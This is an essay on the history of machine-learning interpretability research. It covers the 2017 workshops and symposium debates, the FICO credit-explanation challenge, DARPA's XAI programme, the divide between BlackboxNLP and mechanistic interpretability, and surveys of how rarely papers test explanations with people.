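ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* began in 2016, and Lipton complained there that nobody agreed on what "interpretability" meant. The 2017 programme ranged from the psychology of how people learn concepts to methods for debugging models. Its organisers wanted models that predicted extremely well and that people such as doctors, judges and business executives could understand. In a paper presented at the 2018 workshop, Richard Tomsett and colleagues asked "interpretable to whom?"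 They separated six roles, including the people who build a system, those who operate it, those it makes decisions about, and those who audit it. A method that works for people in one role may be useless to those in another.

A second group worked mostly on heat maps for neural networks. Its workshop, "Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning – Now what?", took place at NIPS on 9 December 2017. Three of the five organisers, Klaus-Robert Müller, Wojciech Samek and Grégoire Montavon, later co-wrote the study showing that the horse classifier relied on source tags. The announcement, NIPS's *Interpreting, Explaining and Visualizing Deep Learning* (2017), acknowledged that the field still lacked theoretical foundations and that nobody had yet demonstrated how useful the methods were in practice.

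One paper at the workshop, by Pieter-Jan Kindermans, Sara Hooker and colleagues, showed what this group would accept as evidence. They changed how the data were recorded without changing the model's outputs, and checked whether each input's score stayed the same. Suppose a lender calculates risk as 2 × debt, and an applicant has debts of 8. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives debt a score of 16. A second lender adds 10 to every debt it records, so it stores the applicant's debt as 18 and calculates risk as 2 × 18 − 20. Both lenders assign the same risk to every applicant, but the method now gives debt a score of 36. Integrated gradients has the same problem if the baseline stays at zero. Plain gradients pass the test because the slope is 2 in both cases.

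The test can be run without volunteers or doctors, which the ICML group might have thought a weakness. The two groups talked to each other, and they differed less in membership than in what they expected a paper to prove. Been Kim sat on the ICML panel, according to ICML's *Panel Discussion* (2017), and gave a talk at the NIPS workshop four months later, as did Caruana.

### The symposium in Long Beach

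Two days before the "Now what?" workshop, NIPS also hosted a symposium on interpretable machine learning in Long Beach, California. Andrew Gordon Wilson, Jason Yosinski, Patrice Simard, Rich Caruana and William Herlands organised it (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017, *Interpretable Machine Learning*). They hoped to bring together people working in isolation on related questions, from causality to AI ethics. One reason they gave in the announcement was that engineers need ways to understand a self-driving car's rare but costly mistakes. They asked for papers of two to four pages and invited arguments against interpretability.

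The 25 papers in the proceedings use several incompatible standards of success. *Globally Optimal Symbolic Regression* looks for the simplest formula that fits the data, and succeeds by proving that no simpler one exists among the formulas searched. *Distill-and-Compare* audits secret risk scores by training one transparent model to imitate the scores and another to predict the actual outcomes, then looking for differences between the two. *Predict Responsibly* explains little about its model, which learns when to pass a case to a human decision-maker and succeeds if the model and the person together are more accurate and fairer.

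In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Bernease Herman worries about testing explanations on people at all, because people tend to prefer simple explanations that fit their expectations. If researchers keep whichever explanations score best with users, they may gradually select for persuasion over accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg later made a similar point when they distinguished faithful explanations from plausible ones.

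Lipton's contribution, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, took its title from a remark people often made to justify interpretability research. He thought the discomfort behind it was reasonable, and asked whether software that doesn't know what a loan is should decide who gets one. But he did not think a field could rest on the claim that doctors would reject opaque models. He wanted researchers to find out what the doctors wouldn't accept, what they wanted instead, and whether that was reasonable and possible.

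Lipton then applied this to the symposium. He asked whether a meeting about a word with no agreed definition should teach beginners the existing tools, or debate which problems need a new model and which need a different kind of AI altogether. He favoured dropping the general word and choosing particular definitions to work on. He considered the choice partly a moral one, because it determines whose needs the research serves. In NIPS's *Panel discussion with Hanna Wallach, Kiri Wagstaff, Suchi Saria, Bolei Zhou* (2017), Lipton joined Wallach, who brought a social scientist's perspective, and panellists from space science (Wagstaff), medicine (Saria) and computer vision (Zhou). Caruana moderated.

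### Is interpretability necessary?

People remember the symposium for its debate on the motion that interpretability is necessary for machine learning. NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017) lists three of the speakers. Caruana and Simard supported the motion. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University opposed it. *My NIPS write up*, by a data scientist attending his first academic conference, recalls how excited the audience was to see these "celebrities" on stage.

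People who weren't there got much of the argument from a Twitter thread, which lost some of the detail. The statistician Dan Simpson read the thread and, in *now andy hear one* (2018), attacked LeCun for a remark that seemed to suggest that clinical researchers try out drugs and hope that not too many people die. A commenter who had checked LeCun's remarks corrected Simpson. LeCun had explained that trials proceed in stages, beginning with animals, and that researchers stop a trial early if too many patients die or if the drug works too well to withhold.

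He argued that testing matters most in the end. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and rightly, because they had evidence that it worked. Likewise, in his view, an explanation of how a model works is welcome but unnecessary if the model has passed a sufficiently careful trial.

Caruana answered with the pneumonia model. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, he said that high accuracy on the test set was not enough to make the team confident in the neural network. His argument seems to be that people can find faults in the testing only if they can interpret the results. LeCun conceded only that one has to be careful when testing.

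LeCun's comparison with drugs is a good one, but machine learning models usually aren't tested as rigorously. A drug trial assigns patients at random and observes the drug's effects, whereas testing a model on held-out data involves no such experiment. Even a randomised trial of the pneumonia model might have missed harm to the patients with asthma.

In the early 1980s, after aspirin had been in use for about 80 years, American researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Neither decades of successful use nor John Vane's 1971 explanation of how aspirin works had revealed the link. Researchers found it by comparing sick children with healthy ones. The case supports both Caruana's worry about harm to a small group and LeCun's view that the remedy is testing.

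Simpson thought the right answer depended on how hard it was to get new data. A program that plays Go can generate as many new games as needed, so its designers don't need to interpret it. In his own fields, new data require a great deal of money or human suffering, or can't be collected at all. Someone who can't interpret a model there can't check whether its predictions make sense. This explains much of the disagreement, since people could keep testing in LeCun's best examples but not in Caruana's.

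*My NIPS write up* raises an objection that its writer found missing from the debate. He borrows the idea of research debt from Chris Olah and Shan Carter. Programmers who write messy code to save time make every later addition harder. Researchers who accept results that nobody understands may similarly make later research harder. This would be a reason to want interpretability even for a model that never harms anyone.

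The same week, Ali Rahimi of Google had told the whole conference that machine learning had become alchemy, as Synced (2017) reported. He meant that researchers relied on tricks without knowing why they worked. LeCun replied, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, that this was insulting and wrong. He wrote that understanding is good, but that in the history of technology the working device has almost always come before the theory, as steam engines came before thermodynamics. Rahimi was complaining about how little people understood training methods, while the symposium was about trained models. In both cases, LeCun defended working systems against a demand for theory.

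In a later conversation with the cardiologist Eric Topol, described in Nabla's *AI in Healthcare*, LeCun again put testing and clinical trials ahead of explainability. He added that what people call explainability is mostly about acceptability, and so is more a social question than a technical one. Lipton had started from nearly the same observation but concluded that researchers should find out what people need, whereas LeCun concluded that they should run better trials.

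### A contest to explain credit decisions

The symposium also launched a challenge intended to give the field a benchmark. FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit scores, ran it with Google and several universities, and released records of about 10,000 applicants for credit secured on their homes, with 23 variables for each. Teams had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and to explain their predictions.

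Anyone could score the predictions against what the borrowers had done, but scoring the explanations required judges. FICO announced the results in 2018. A team from IBM Research won with a method that learns short rules made of "and" and "or" conditions. A Duke University team led by Cynthia Rudin received a separate award for a transparent model with an interactive display that showed users how each group of variables contributed to the risk.

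In an article about the contest, Rudin and Joanna Radin wrote that the organisers had expected teams to build a complicated model and then explain it. The Duke team found that a transparent model was about as accurate, so it didn't need a complicated one. Rudin and Radin also described a vote at the same conference, in which the audience chose between a human surgeon whose patients died 15% of the time and a robot surgeon that nobody could question, whose patients died 2% of the time. Everyone but one person chose the robot, and the dissenter asked why the robot had to be a black box. The question was fair, since the audience wasn't offered a transparent robot. But surgery is closer to image recognition than to credit scoring, and it's much less clear that a transparent robot would have been available.

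The contest produced a data set that researchers still use, but not a way to rank explanations. A new team can download the records, train a model and find out in minutes whether its predictions beat IBM's, but it can't do the same for its explanations because the contest's judges are no longer scoring entries.

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe one paradigm whose members believe that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and another whose members believe that black-box models can be too. Each side has its own way of ensuring faithfulness, so a result that convinces one may not convince the other. They suggest looking for further options. One is to design models whose faithfulness is easy to measure, even though their workings are too complex to follow, which would give the two sides something to compare.

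### DARPA and the fairness researchers

The American military's research agency, DARPA, ran an explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021 that funded about a dozen teams. As a condition of funding, each team had to build a system that explained itself and then measure whether users were satisfied, could predict its behaviour, did their task better and trusted it to an appropriate degree. In a retrospective on the programme, David Gunning and colleagues counted about 12,700 participants, most of whom took part online. This was more than three times as many as in the apartment-price experiments.

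They found that people preferred a system with explanations to one without. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and could make it worse if they took too much effort to read. They also reported that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. This sounds more encouraging than the experiments with clinicians and apartment prices, where explanations did little or nothing to protect people from a model's mistakes. However, the retrospective summarises many different systems without combining their results into one estimate, and two of its four writers had managed the programme. It is reasonable evidence that explanations can help people notice errors in some systems, but not that they usually do.

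Researchers concerned with fairness and accountability, who had been meeting at workshops since 2014, started a conference in New York in 2018 that is now called FAccT. Many of its members come from law and the social sciences, and they tend to ask whether someone affected by a decision can challenge it. Challenging a decision often requires no explanation of the model. At the first conference, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented tests of three commercial programs that classified a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The researchers had no access to the programs' workings and needed only photographs of a more balanced set of faces. The companies could check the result themselves.

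This is the strongest practical argument for LeCun's side, and it came from people much more critical of the industry than he was. It works only for groups that somebody has thought to compare, and average error rates are little help to a refused borrower who wants to know what to change. The same conference has also published a good deal of research on explaining individual decisions, including Bhatt and colleagues' interviews about how organisations use such explanations.

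The World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence, which first met in Lisbon in July 2023, is the broadest of these meetings. It accepts new methods, applications in medicine or finance, and philosophical papers. A researcher presenting a heat map for one kind of scan may share a session with another who doubts that heat maps explain anything. The organisers have made it easier for such researchers to find each other, but acceptance doesn't imply that a paper has met any one standard.

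### Two groups that study language models

Computational linguists started BlackboxNLP in 2018 as a workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language. Many of them wanted to know whether the networks had learned grammar. In a typical paper, researchers trained a probe to detect a property such as whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. Their goal was a peer-reviewed finding about language or a particular family of networks.

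Mechanistic interpretability developed separately. Chris Olah introduced the name to distinguish the study of features and circuits from the heat maps that then dominated the field. He and his colleagues published long illustrated articles online, many of them on company websites. Many of their readers came to the subject because they feared that advanced AI could become dangerous. Researchers in this community count an explanation as successful if it describes a mechanism and holds up when they intervene on the model. Few of them test explanations on ordinary users, because the people who use their explanations are other researchers.

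Mechanistic interpretability researchers held their first dedicated workshop at ICML in Vienna in 2024. Their second, at NeurIPS 2025, attracted over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. The third was planned around the dispute between ambitious and pragmatic approaches. In April 2026, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) invited submissions for a meeting in Seoul on 10 or 11 July. Because the workshop doesn't formally publish papers, the organisers welcomed unfinished research, as well as papers that ICML had already accepted or NeurIPS was still reviewing. This suits a field where results are out of date within months, but it also means that acceptance shows only that reviewers found a paper worth discussing.

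Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described the divide in a 2024 paper, *Mechanistic?* They found that people use "mechanistic" in at least four ways. The narrowest technical sense covers claims about causes inside a network, and a broader one covers any research on a network's internals. People also use the word for a particular community, whatever methods its members use. By the broad technical definition, many BlackboxNLP papers were mechanistic years before their writers heard the term. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the divide more to the two groups' different origins and meeting places than to their methods.

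Each group has reasons for paying little attention to the other. A linguist reviewing an online article may find striking examples but no statistics or comparison with earlier methods. A mechanistic researcher may regard a probe as weak evidence, because a probe can detect information that the network never uses. Researchers who publish mainly for one group also have little to gain from citing the other. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that his own field had neglected earlier academic work, such as research on training networks so that each unit represents a separate property, and was rediscovering parts of it.

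This separation has delayed some findings. The scrambling test for heat maps dates from 2018, but Heap and colleagues didn't try something similar on language models until 2025, well over a year after researchers began publishing sparse autoencoder features. If both communities had routinely required the test, researchers would have known the result much sooner.

In 2025 the two groups tried a common test. BlackboxNLP ran a shared task, a contest in which every team works on the same problem, using a benchmark that mechanistic researchers had built. One part asked for the circuit behind a language model's behaviour on tasks such as arithmetic. The benchmark scores a circuit C by

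faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m measures how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every connection disrupted. If the whole network scores 3.0, the disrupted one 0.5 and the circuit 2.5, the circuit's faithfulness is 2.0 / 2.5, or 0.8. The organisers averaged this over circuits of different sizes so that a team couldn't win just by keeping nearly the whole network. The score can exceed 1 if the missing parts had been moving the model towards the wrong answer, so the benchmark has a second measure that penalises any distance from 1.

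Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit contest and improved on earlier results. Only one team entered the other part, on locating variables in the network's activity. Turnout was small compared with the 600 people at the mechanistic workshop a few weeks later. But the leaderboard is still open, and anyone can now submit a circuit and get a score comparable with everyone else's.

The score measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and a circuit can score 1 even if nobody understands it. Two circuits with no parts in common can also both score 1, as they would in the three-neuron lending network. So the contest can rank methods for finding circuits, but not the explanations people write about them.

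### How papers test their explanations

Few papers test their explanations in this kind of contest. Meike Nauta and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced a new explanation method at leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, such as a few heat maps that looked sensible, and one in five tested the explanations with people. The review covers the period of the workshops and the symposium, when researchers were openly complaining about weak evaluation. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) still found it unclear what common concepts could be used to evaluate the methods. They proposed three: how well the model predicts, how well the interpretation describes what the model learned, and whether the interpretation is relevant to the people who will read it.

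Nauta and colleagues listed twelve properties that an explanation might have. Correctness is roughly what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness, compactness is about length, and coherence is how well an explanation agrees with what people already believe. Correctness and coherence can conflict. A correct explanation of the horse classifier would highlight a source tag and score badly for coherence, while a heat map highlighting the horse would look coherent but be wrong. A paper that reports only the properties on which its method does well can therefore look rigorous and still mislead.

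In 2025 Ashley Suh and colleagues published a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers that used words related to explainability. Of these, 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a method, and 128 (0.7% of the 18,254) reported a study with people.

The 0.7% and one-in-five figures differ partly because they cover different kinds of papers. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that proposed a new method at a selective conference. The larger collection includes papers that apply an existing tool, for example to crop diseases, and whose writers may never have claimed that anyone would understand the result better. The search could also have missed studies that described their participants in other words. Nauta and colleagues found that about 60 of some 300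 papers had tested explanations with people, so a total of 128 among 18,000 is probably too low, but even in their sample about four in five papers had no such test.

Not every paper needs a user study, since a method for finding circuits can be good even if no volunteer has seen its output. The low figures matter most for papers that claim to make a model understandable to doctors or customers but offer no evidence from either group.

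Researchers who study performance had settled a dispute by measurement before most of the interpretability symposia began. In 2012, teams competed to label photographs from the ImageNet collection, and the organisers kept the correct labels for the test photographs secret. A neural network from the University of Toronto failed to include the right label among its five guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the best rival system. Researchers who had doubted neural networks for years could accept the result without liking the design or trusting the team, and within a few years most of them were using such networks.

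No explanation method has settled an argument in that way. Even when the correct explanations were known, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that the best method depended on how they measured success. Teams in the credit contest worked from the same data, but judges had to assess their entries. DARPA's teams shared a list of things to measure, but each tested its own system on its own users. People who think heat maps are useless and people who rely on them every day can still both cite published evaluations that support their view.
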